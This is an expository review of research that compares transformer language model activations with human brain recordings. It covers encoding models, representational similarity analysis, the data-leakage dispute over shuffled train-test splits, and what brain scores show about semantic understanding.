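# Brain-like structures in large language models and what they show about understanding meaning

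## What is compared: transformers, the brain's systems for meaning, and understanding

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. As a model processes a sentence, it computes numbers that researchers can compare with the recorded brain activity of a person reading or hearing the same sentence. A research field has grown around this comparison since the late 2010s. Its founding result is that a fairly simple formula can use the model's numbers to predict part of the person's brain response. Researchers call the degree of resemblance brain alignment. This is unrelated to alignment in AI safety, which means agreement with human goals or values.

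Researchers disagree about how much the resemblance shows. On an ambitious reading, models trained only on text have come to represent meaning somewhat as people do. On a modest reading, any system that tracks words will share some statistics with a brain that does the same, so the resemblance shows little about understanding. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what a transformer computes, which parts of the brain process which kinds of meaning, how much a brain scanner can detect, and what "understanding" means.

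### How a transformer processes text

Almost every model in this literature is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then gets a vector (a list of numbers) from a lookup table called the embedding matrix. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and brain researchers still use widely, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, "bank" gets the same vector from the table whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

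Context comes in through the layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the design as a running total for each token, the "residual stream", to which every layer adds something:

vector after layer l = vector after layer l − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the only step at which information passes from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector q(i), and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector k(j). The match between query and key sets a weight:

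a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The head then applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the total for token i. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) gives a sentence that shows why this is useful: "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table." Six words separate "keys" from "are". When the model has just reached "cabinet", a head that puts a large weight on "keys" can bring the information that the subject is plural to that position in a single step.

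The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the numbers in the middle of this block. Comparisons with the brain usually use the term "unit" for one coordinate of a model's vector at one layer. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

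After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the matrices to make that token more likely. Some models, such as BERT, instead learn to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on narrower material or on human ratings of its answers. The prediction objective includes no brain data, and it involves meaning only to the extent that meaning helps predict the next word.

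### The language network and the wider cortex

The best-studied part of the brain's language system is the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas that lie in the left hemisphere in most people. It responds when someone listens, reads or speaks. In the scanning studies that Mahowald and colleagues review, it responds little or not at all when the same person does arithmetic, follows a logical argument, reads computer code, listens to music or interprets a gesture. Similarly, some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language because of brain damage, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect.

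Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language network represents a fair amount of meaning, but only of a shallow kind. The network's activity looks similar for a sentence and its paraphrase, and for the same sentence in two languages, so it must reflect more than the particular words. Yet "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" activates the network as strongly as a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Casto and colleagues infer that knowledge of the world does not constrain the representations the network builds, and they compare its level of understanding to that of GPT-2. This inference is uncertain, because two sentences can activate an area equally strongly but produce different patterns of activity in it. They hypothesize that deep understanding begins when the language network passes information to other parts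 of the brain, a step they call exportation.

Those other parts include the regions that store knowledge of what things are, which occupy a much larger share of the cortex than language does. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* places the core language network between the sensory regions on one side and widely scattered regions that encode word meaning on the other. Language and knowledge of things can fail independently. People with semantic dementia still speak fluently but lose facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and they do no better when tested with pictures. Following a story over many sentences seems to depend on the default network, which integrates information over long stretches of both speech and film, whereas the language network does not appear to track structure beyond the clause.

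Hard reasoning uses the multiple demand network, which is active in logic, mathematics and reading code, even when the problem is posed in words. Thinking about what other people believe uses the theory-of-mind network, centred on the right temporo-parietal junction, an area behind the right ear. This area responds to a passage about a character's false belief and to a silent film that requires the same kind of inference, but not to a logically similar passage about a physical representation such as a photograph. Casto and colleagues regard theory of mind as the one clear case of exportation. They have only preliminary evidence for the regions that handle places and physical objects. Researchers still dispute the well-known finding that words like "lick", "pick" and "kick" activate the matching parts of motor cortex, and some related effects have failed to replicate.

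Researchers also dispute where the language network ends. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* mapped individuals one at a time and found parts of the network outside the classical areas, for instance in the cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the hemisphere, while neighbouring networks hardly responded to the same sentences. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, object to localised accounts in general and hold that language depends on shifting interactions among cortical areas, deeper structures and the fibres that connect them. The dispute matters in practice because a brain score averaged over the language network answers a different question about meaning from one averaged over the whole cortex.

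### What the recordings resolve

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly by measuring blood oxygen. A typical dataset divides the brain into about 100,000 voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), a study that decodes text from brain scans, gives the usual sampling interval as 2 seconds. The blood response is also delayed and spread out over time, so a single measurement can reflect everything a person heard over the previous 8 seconds or so. Natural speech runs at two or three words a second, so fMRI gives little information about which word caused a response, though it shows fairly well where the response occurred.

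Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal, and its source is hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields instead, is equally fast and locates the source somewhat better. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) used recordings of 102 people who read sentences in both an fMRI and an MEG scanner. In the MEG data, activity began in the visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared and reached temporal and frontal areas between 150 and 500 milliseconds, all within a quarter of the time one fMRI sample takes.

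Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures both the timing and the location of brain activity well, because the electrodes lie directly on the surface of the brain. Its coverage is limited, because only patients awaiting surgery, mostly for epilepsy, have such electrodes, and surgeons place them where the patient's treatment requires. Casto and colleagues note that no single method yet combines broad coverage with fine resolution in both space and time, so they expect progress on exportation to need several methods at once.

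The two systems have little in common physically. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, describe the brain's language system as billions of living neurons, with connections that run in both directions between regions and keep changing with experience. A transformer is a set of matrices on computer chips. For each token, the computation runs from the first layer to the last without looping back, and the matrices normally stay fixed after training. Attention gives the model direct access to every earlier token in its context window, whereas the human language network appears to hold only short stretches of speech. Children learn language while they look, touch, move and deal with other people, and Mahowald and colleagues cite a likely range of 10 to 100 million words heard by age ten. Large models train on vastly more words, and many of the models in brain studies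 have learned only from text.

### Four methods of comparison

Because transformers and brains have such different parts, researchers compare patterns of activity rather than trying to match individual units to neurons. They do this mainly with encoding models and representational similarity analysis. They use probes and ablation to study the model on its own.

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. The experimenter plays a story to a person in the scanner, runs the text of the story through the language model, and lines the two records up in time. Call the activations X, with one row per time point and one column per unit, and the voxel responses Y. Ridge regression, in the form that *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) states, looks for the table of weights W that minimises

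‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and it has the exact solution W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how heavy it is. Without the penalty the regression would have far too much freedom: 768 units, which researchers enter several times over at different delays to allow for the slow blood response, already give thousands of weights per voxel, and a session in the scanner may yield only a few thousand time points. To choose λ, researchers try many values and keep the one that predicts best on data set aside for the purpose. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), for example, searches from 0.0001 to 10,000, after compressing the activations to 100 dimensions.

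The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on text that was not used in the fitting. Raw scores tend to be small, partly because single measurements of single voxels consist mostly of noise. Caucheteux and King report an average fMRI score of 0.048 for the middle layer of a typical transformer.

To allow for the noise, researchers often divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that any model could reach on the same data. If a voxel's raw correlation is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, they report 0.5. One way to estimate the ceiling is to play the same story repeatedly and see how much of the response comes back each time. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) uses ten repeats and the formula

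ceiling = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) × noise power / signal power)

where N is the number of repeats that go into the average. Take a voxel in which the noise power is 5.25 times the signal power. On a single hearing its ceiling is 0.4. After averaging over ten hearings the ceiling for the same voxel is 0.81, so raw scores from two laboratories can differ a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with the language model.

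Normalized scores also need careful reading. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts brain responses to films from their text, sound and images, reaches a normalized correlation of 0.54, which the paper equates with 54% of the explainable variance. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the figure should be about 29%. The ceiling used to normalize scores can also mislead. Caucheteux and King estimated theirs by predicting each person's brain responses from everyone else's. In fMRI, the ceiling was 0.060 and the model scored 0.048, or 80% of it. In MEG, the ceiling was 0.020 and the model scored 0.041, about twice the supposed maximum. Evidently other people's brain responses predict one person's MEG signal poorly, so a ceiling of this kind is more a reference point than a limit.

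Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids regression. It asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of items as similar. Suppose the items are "dog", "wolf" and "car", which make three pairs:

| Pair | Similarity in the model | Similarity in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| dog – wolf | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| dog – car | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| wolf – car | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the pairs 1, 2, 3 and the brain area ranks them 1, 3, 2. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (0² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5. This score is not meaningful with only three pairs, since half of all possible orderings would score 0.5 or better. Real studies use more items. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compares fMRI, EEG and the layers of a vision network on 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Researchers usually tabulate dissimilarities, and Nili, Wingfield and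 colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the resulting table as a record of which distinctions a system emphasises or plays down.

*Representational geometry* explains that RSA is attractive because it doesn't require matching individual voxels to units. Basic RSA is also a stricter comparison than an encoding model, because it counts every unit and voxel, relevant or not, while an encoding model can pick out a few useful units and give the rest weights near zero.

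A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that this result is a correlation. The model may not use the information, and researchers need controls to rule out the possibility that the probe learned the task by itself.

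Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part, such as an attention head, by switching it off and checking what the model can no longer do. The simplest way is to replace the head's output with zeros, but Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, warn that zeros may be values that never occurred in training, so the model may break down for reasons unrelated to the head's normal job. Using the head's average output over many inputs is safer, but it can have the same problem: if the normal outputs lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real output falls. A third option is to substitute the head's output from a parallel input. For example, one can run the model on a sentence about a "key", insert the head's output from the same sentence about "keys", and check whether the verb becomes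 plural.

### Five abilities within understanding

None of these methods measures understanding itself. Casto and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed behavioural test of how deeply someone has understood a sentence. It is easier to make progress on narrower abilities, and semantic understanding includes at least five that experimenters can test separately.

The most basic kind of understanding is word meaning, such as knowing that a wolf is more like a dog than like a car, and in what respects. Composition is building the meaning of a sentence from its words and their arrangement, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. Casto and colleagues give an example that misleads many readers, "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no coherent meaning.

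Tracking the situation means recording who and what exists in the story and what state they are in. Mahowald and colleagues give an example of the kind of error language models have made: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Each sentence is fine alone, but together they don't make sense because the second refers to a dog that the first doesn't introduce.

Grounding is the connection between a word and the things in the world it is about. For example, a person who knows the word "lemon" has usually tasted one. Whether text alone can substitute for this kind of experience is partly an empirical question, and Casto and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about how well ungrounded models represent sensory and motor features. Philosophical theories of meaning also differ on whether grounding is necessary.

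The remaining ability is flexible use, which means drawing conclusions from what one has understood, and acting on it, in new situations. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring that if the syntax has improved, the semantics has too. The failures they collect come from models of 2023 and earlier, so they do not show what current systems can do, but they do show that a system can have one of these abilities without another.

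This division roughly matches one in the brain. Mahowald and colleagues class word meaning (in the linguistic sense) and composition as "formal" competence, which the language network supports. They class world knowledge, situation tracking and social reasoning as "functional" competence, which depends on other networks. Predicting the language network's activity well is therefore evidence about a model's first two abilities, but even a high score is much less evidence about the other three.

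### Three strengths of claim

Even for a single ability, "the model is like the brain" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the two systems carry some of the same information. A stronger claim is that they organise it alike, with the same items close together and the same distinctions prominent. A telephone directory sorted by name and one sorted by street, for example, carry the same information but organise it differently. The strongest claim is that the two systems compute the result by similar steps. Similar organisation does not guarantee this, because two programs can produce the same sorted list by methods that share no intermediate step.

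An encoding model on its own supports the weakest claim. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a significant prediction shows that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. The paper's tutorial example illustrates how little that can be. The researchers labelled the objects and actions in short silent film clips and used the labels to predict the brain activity of people who watched them. The labels predicted responses in the early visual cortex, which processes edges and motion, not categories like "animal". Certain kinds of objects tend to move in certain ways, so the labels also carried information about motion. When the researchers fitted motion features alongside the labels, the labels kept their predictive power only in areas that respond to categories.

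Language models have a similar problem. Transformers with random weights still reached an average fMRI score of 0.019 in Caucheteux and King's data, about two-fifths of the score for the trained model's middle layer. These transformers had learned nothing, so learned meaning cannot explain their score.

RSA provides evidence about organisation, as does evidence that a model has separate parts for language and reasoning, like the brain. Neither is enough to support the claim about computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that inferring a shared mechanism requires behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence as well as prediction. Ablation provides causal evidence about the model. For the brain, researchers depend largely on damage from strokes, disease and surgery, which does not follow the borders of the regions under study.

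Comparisons at all three levels require a model's activations, which companies do not release for their closed systems, so most of the work uses small open models such as GPT-2 and the smaller Llamas. Caucheteux and King trained their own transformers, with 4 to 12 layers. In July 2026, *The Capacity of Thought* still used GPT-1, from 2018, as its baseline and Llama 3.2, from 2024, as the newer model. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and most were trained on images as well as text, so it is only a conjecture that results about GPT-2 apply to them.

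## Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

Early encoding studies of language usually tested one or a few models on a single set of brain recordings. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models on three sets, and much of the later debate concerns their results. The simplest model was GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Others were recurrent networks, which process text word by word and update a running summary as they go. Most were transformers, such as BERT and GPT-2. The researchers computed each model's brain score in the language network as a share of the noise ceiling.

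| Dataset | Participants | Material | Recording | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT-2 XL, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read one sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | 52 separate sentences, read one word at a time | ECoG | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes, heard | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

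GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, did best overall. It has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers. The study's famous figure of "nearly 100%" is a percentage of a low ceiling. On the passages, matching the ceiling means a raw correlation of about 0.32, which explains roughly a tenth of the variance in the measured responses. On the stories, where following the content over several minutes ought to matter most, the raw correlation was about 0.06.

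Schrimpf and colleagues also found that the better a model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, the higher its brain score, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. Performance on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that the human language system is itself optimized to predict upcoming words in order to extract meaning. The evidence was not overwhelming, since a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in brain scores between models unexplained, and the relationship was not significant in the ECoG data alone.

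Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. A random vector for each word, of the same length but without the transformer, stayed below 15%. They concluded that the transformer design itself contributes to the match, and speculated that human cortex might likewise start out with a structure that makes language quick to learn.

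### Choosing sentences that raise or lower the response

A regression that captures something about the language network should also work on new sentences and new people. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. The researchers averaged the responses to each sentence across the left-hemisphere language network and the five people, then fitted a ridge regression to predict that average from the activations in layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.56.

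They then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the model and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new participants read these mixed in with the original thousand. Their responses were 85.7% higher to the drive sentences than to the original sentences, and 97.5% lower to the suppress sentences. When four more participants read the sentences in blocks grouped by type, the differences were much smaller, at 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. For individual sentences, predicted and observed responses in the first three participants correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and at 0.30 across the original thousand alone.

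This is good evidence that the regression generalizes. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because the regression predicted only one number per sentence, the strength of the language network's response. The suppress sentences include "We were sitting on the couch" and "They walked out onto the balcony". The drive sentences include "Turin loves me not, nor will" and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes". Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of ten sentence properties and found that the strength of the response depended largely on surprisal (how improbable the words are in context) and on how well formed the sentence is. So the model can predict how hard the language network will work on a sentence, but two sentences with unrelated meanings may require the same amount of work, and a single number can't distinguish them.

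To find still better stimuli, the researchers used an algorithm that rewrote random sentences step by step to push the predicted response up or down. In two participants, the rewritten sentences raised the response by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because many had turned into lists of words, which were absent from the regression's training data.

### How shuffled splits leak information

The most damaging criticism of the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues is that it used a shuffled split to divide the recordings into a training set, for fitting the regression, and a test set, for scoring it. A shuffled split assigns sentences to the two sets at random, so the second sentence of a passage can be in the test set while the first, third and fourth are in the training set. A contiguous split would have kept each passage together in one set.

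*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how this affects the scores. The same group published a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). Idan Blank co-authored both papers and the 2021 study.

Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, and only partly because of the words. If someone's attention drifts during a passage, for instance, a voxel's response may be low for all four of its sentences. Under a shuffled split, the regression can be trained on three of those low responses and tested on the fourth, which it can predict just by matching the test sentence to the other three. A language model's activations make this matching easy, since neighbouring sentences share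 a topic and the model processes each sentence with the earlier ones as context. The result is then counted as a successful prediction of the brain's response to a sentence, although the regression may have done little more than copy the responses on either side.

To measure how much a model could gain this way, the group built a set of features with no linguistic content whatsoever. They call it the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, or OASM. Every sentence gets a feature of its own, and the researchers then blur the features within each passage, so that sentences close together look similar and sentences from different passages have nothing in common. For a passage of four sentences, rounded and slightly simplified, the result looks like this:

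| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Features of all other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sentence 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose sentence 2 is in the test set and the voxel's response was low throughout the passage. The regression learns negative weights for features 1 to 4 from sentences 1, 3 and 4. Sentence 2 has large values on the same features, so the regression correctly predicts a low response, even though the features hold no information about any word. If the whole passage is in the test set instead, features 1 to 4 are zero for every training sentence, so their weights stay at zero and the regression can only predict the average training response for each of the four sentences. OASM's score under a contiguous split is therefore zero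 by construction.

With shuffled splits, OASM matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues also measured how much of the language model's success OASM could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(both together) − R²(OASM alone)] / R²(language model alone)

R² is the share of variance in the held-out responses that a regression explains. If the language model alone explained 5% of the variance, OASM 4.5% and both together 5.5%, the language model would add 1 percentage point to what OASM explains. OASM would then account for the other 4 of the language model's 5 points, or 80%. In the actual results, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance the language model explained for the passages, over 50% for the ECoG sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. GPT-2 XL's score fell under contiguous splits but stayed significantly above zero on every dataset.

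Sentences from the same passage are alike in meaning as well as close in time, so some of what OASM predicts is probably a real response to language. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a shuffled split on these data can't separate the effect of meaning from that of timing. They add that features built only from passage boundaries teach us nothing about how people process language.

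If shuffling merely raised every score by the same amount, comparisons between models or layers would survive it. They don't. Feghhi and colleagues computed the score of each layer of GPT-2 XL on the passages under both kinds of split. With shuffling, the early and late layers did best, whereas with contiguous splits it was the middle layers. The two profiles correlated at −0.929 in one of the dataset's two experiments and −0.764 in the other, which means that a researcher who used the shuffled scores to find the "most brain-like" layer would have picked some of the worst. (Oddly, the 2021 article itself shows the middle layers ahead. The scores that its authors released show the opposite, and Feghhi and colleagues could not explain the difference.)

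The reversal is less general than it appears from those two numbers. Hadidi and colleagues repeated the comparison, representing each sentence by the vector of its last token, the average of its token vectors, or their sum. On the passages, the correlations were −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85. On the ECoG sentences, they were positive, between 0.52 and 0.61. On the stories, two were negative and one was positive.

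The claims about types of model also held up poorly. In 2021, models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, appeared more brain-like than models that see the text on both sides. This was partly because the researchers used the last token, which favors left-to-right models because in them only the last token has access to the whole sentence. Even with contiguous splits, left-to-right transformers were significantly ahead in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons using the last token, but in fewer than 10% using any other method.

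On these datasets, better next-word prediction also did not reliably go with a higher brain score among the 34 models that use context. The link appeared only when the comparison included fixed word vectors such as GloVe, which are bad at predicting both words and brain activity.

### Position, word rate and the untrained models

Contiguous splits stop the leak, but they don't identify what produces the remaining score. The Los Angeles group therefore compared the language models with a few simple features. For the passages, these were a sentence's position in its passage and its length in words; for the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence; and for the stories, the time since the story began and the number of words spoken in each two-second window.

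On every dataset, these features accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. The untrained model added nothing significant to them in any voxel, electrode or brain region.

Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector. The position vectors are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences at the same place in different passages have similar activations. The information about length comes from the feed-forward blocks. Their non-linear function leaves positive numbers largely unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, so its outputs are positive on average. Summing the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence also sums this positive offset. The offset is about twice as large for a sentence of twenty tokens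 as for one of ten, so a regression can estimate the sentence's length from the sum.

This removes the main reason to think the transformer design is brain-like in itself. A model that keeps track of position and length, even one much simpler than a transformer, will match any recording in which position and length matter.

Trained models predict brain activity better than untrained ones, but only slightly on these data. On the passages, Hadidi and colleagues found that position, length and GloVe vectors together accounted for over 85% of what trained GPT-2 XL predicted. On the other two datasets, GloVe did not improve on position and word count, which alone accounted for over 80% in the ECoG data and nearly 100% in the story data. GPT-2 XL significantly improved on these predictions in about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the regions in the story data. Results were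 similar for three other models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family.

Word position is not necessarily noise, however. In many of the ECoG electrodes, activity rises from word to word over a sentence, and the researchers who first reported this in 2016 interpreted it as the brain gradually constructing the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words will predict that rise without containing any meaning, so it may be standing in for composition. The experiment can't determine whether it is. If it is, a language model that doesn't improve predictions beyond those from word position could still represent what the brain was doing.

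### How far the criticism reaches

The preprint of the larger study circulated in 2025 under a harsher title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Nastase (2025), who builds encoding models himself, responded in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would extend it to the whole field, where most researchers had not made the mistake.

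Nastase checked a number of papers and found contiguous splits in several by Caucheteux, King and their colleagues, and in work by his own collaborators. Alexander Huth's group typically tests on a story that wasn't used to fit the regression. Nastase acknowledges that his sample reflects the work he knows best, but the published version of the study supports him with a wider count. Of 28 language studies that used other datasets, only one shuffled. Nearly all of the eight studies that Hadidi and colleagues identify as having shuffled used the same three datasets as Schrimpf and colleagues.

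Nastase also argues that the three datasets are unusual. They are small, with ten, five and five participants, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages presented in a fixed rhythm. That rhythm may dominate the signal and make position look more important than it would be in ordinary listening. The choice of voxels may also matter, because all these studies used only voxels in areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. The response in those areas may be uniformly strong for any sentence, whereas an encoding model relies on responses that vary from one sentence to the next. Other laboratories have found strong encoding performance in many voxels outside these areas.

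Some of the disputed results hold up in better data. Caucheteux and King compared brain scores with word-prediction accuracy over 32 transformer designs, each at 100 stages of training. They found correlations of 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG, each using data from roughly a hundred people. Huth's group also found this relationship in people who had each listened to five hours of stories. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports a related pattern for model size.

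These correlations need careful interpretation because a sample that follows models from random weights to the end of training includes many that can barely predict anything. The difference between these and competent models can produce a strong correlation by itself. The GloVe vectors had this effect in the reanalysis. Hadidi and colleagues also note that in Caucheteux and King's own data, brain scores and word prediction can diverge late in training. They describe the wider literature as mixed but leaning towards a positive relationship, which seems fair.

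The final version of their paper makes narrower claims than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed theoretically interesting connections on the three datasets "largely" to fragile methods and confounds. In the 2026 abstract, they attribute "some apparent alignment" to such problems and say that many studies avoid them. Some technical weaknesses that Nastase had pointed out are also gone. For example, the preprint analysis scaled the features using the entire dataset before splitting it, which leaked a small amount of information from the test set into training. The published analysis scales them using only the training set.

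A few findings still need to be rechecked because they rest on shuffled splits, and nobody has settled whether they hold without them. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, by Hosseini and colleagues (2024), reports that GPT-2-style models predict the brain well after training on about as much text as a child hears. Hadidi and colleagues point out that, with the same kind of split, OASM does about as well as fully trained GPT-2 XL, even though OASM isn't trained on any text.

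### What information carries the match

Even if the train-test splits are sound and the regression predicts brain activity better than position and word count do, its score could still come from the meanings of single words, from how the words combine, or from something else the language model computes.

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, tried to separate these by altering the text that GPT-2 XL read. The brain recordings came from people reading the intact passages. One original sentence was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen." In some versions, the researchers swapped the positions of more and more words, up to a complete reversal ("pollen produce that plants local…"). In others, they kept only the nouns or only the function words ("in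 every to that"). They also replaced the sentence with a paraphrase, with another sentence from the same passage or topic, or with an unrelated sentence about mosquitos. Then they measured how well the model's activations for each version predicted the brain response to the original.

The study found that word order and function words contributed little to the match between the model's activations and brain activity, while losing the content words reduced it most. On this account, the match arises mainly because the activations represent which things a sentence is about.

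This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, Kauf and colleagues report that the changes that lowered the brain score most also moved the model's activations furthest from their values for the intact sentence, and deleting every noun and verb is a bigger change than swapping neighbouring words. Second, the study used shuffled splits (and, unlike most of the others, reported this). Shuffling could favour this result because words like "beekeeper" and "pollen" are enough to identify the passage, while word order is not, and responses to the rest of the passage were available in training.

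When Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings with contiguous splits, position and length accounted for about 55% of what GloVe's word vectors predicted and over 80% of what a measure of sentence structure predicted. Adding GloVe to position and length significantly improved predictions in 7.6% of voxels, while adding sentence structure did so in almost none. This still favours word meaning, but they consider the dataset unsuitable for separating the two because both overlap so much with simpler features.

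In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2024), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained a language model further on the story that people had read in the scanner. This made the model better at predicting the story's words and also raised its brain score. The higher score might have come from better prediction or from better knowledge of the story's individual words. To separate these effects, they scrambled the word order of the model's input, which disrupts prediction but preserves what the model has learned about single words. They then compared the altered models to subtract both contributions, and part of the improvement remained. So the match includes some information that depends on several words together. Later experiments tested whether it includes something as specific as who did what to whom, using sentences that swap the two roles.

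The theory of predictive coding holds that the brain constantly anticipates its input and corrects itself when the input differs. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) found that language models that are better at predicting text are also better at predicting brain activity, which could suggest that the brain and the models are doing the same thing. They argue for a different explanation, that learning to predict words forces a model to discover a wide range of useful features of language, many of which the brain also needs for its own purposes. In support, they show that skill at predicting words does not uniquely explain which representations fit the brain well. Within a single model, the layers that best predict the next word are worse at predicting brain activity than other layers are.

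That last finding fits poorly with the predictive-coding interpretation. If a shared objective produced the likeness, we would expect the likeness to be greatest where the model is closest to making its prediction. The finding removes the support that brain scores seemed to give predictive coding as a theory of the brain, but it doesn't refute the theory, which has separate evidence, such as the electrical responses that follow an unexpected word. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) weakened the connection further by training models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at predicting text.

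"Feature discovery" would also explain why training matters so much in the larger datasets, because a model must be trained on a lot of text before it has useful features in common with the brain. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* reaches a compatible conclusion across languages, that alignment follows the training data and not the structural type of the language. But the account is hard to test, because almost any match between two systems that process language could be attributed to useful features that both have found. Until someone specifies which features, we can't conclude much from it about whether what the systems share amounts to understanding.

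### What a high brain score licenses

A high score alone is weak evidence of shared linguistic information, because position and word count can produce one. To count as evidence, the score must come from text separate from the training material and exceed what simple features achieve on the same split. Studies that use long stories often include some of these simple features already. Nastase lists word rate, the rate of speech sounds and periods of silence among the usual ones. Fewer studies control for position.

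The next comparison is with fixed word vectors. If a language model also predicts brain activity better than those do, its activations carry information from context that is also present in the brain response. This would be evidence of composition only in the weak sense that both the model's vector for a word and the activity in the voxel reflect the surrounding words. The three datasets of the 2021 study provide little evidence even for this. Larger recordings of people listening to stories are better suited to testing it.

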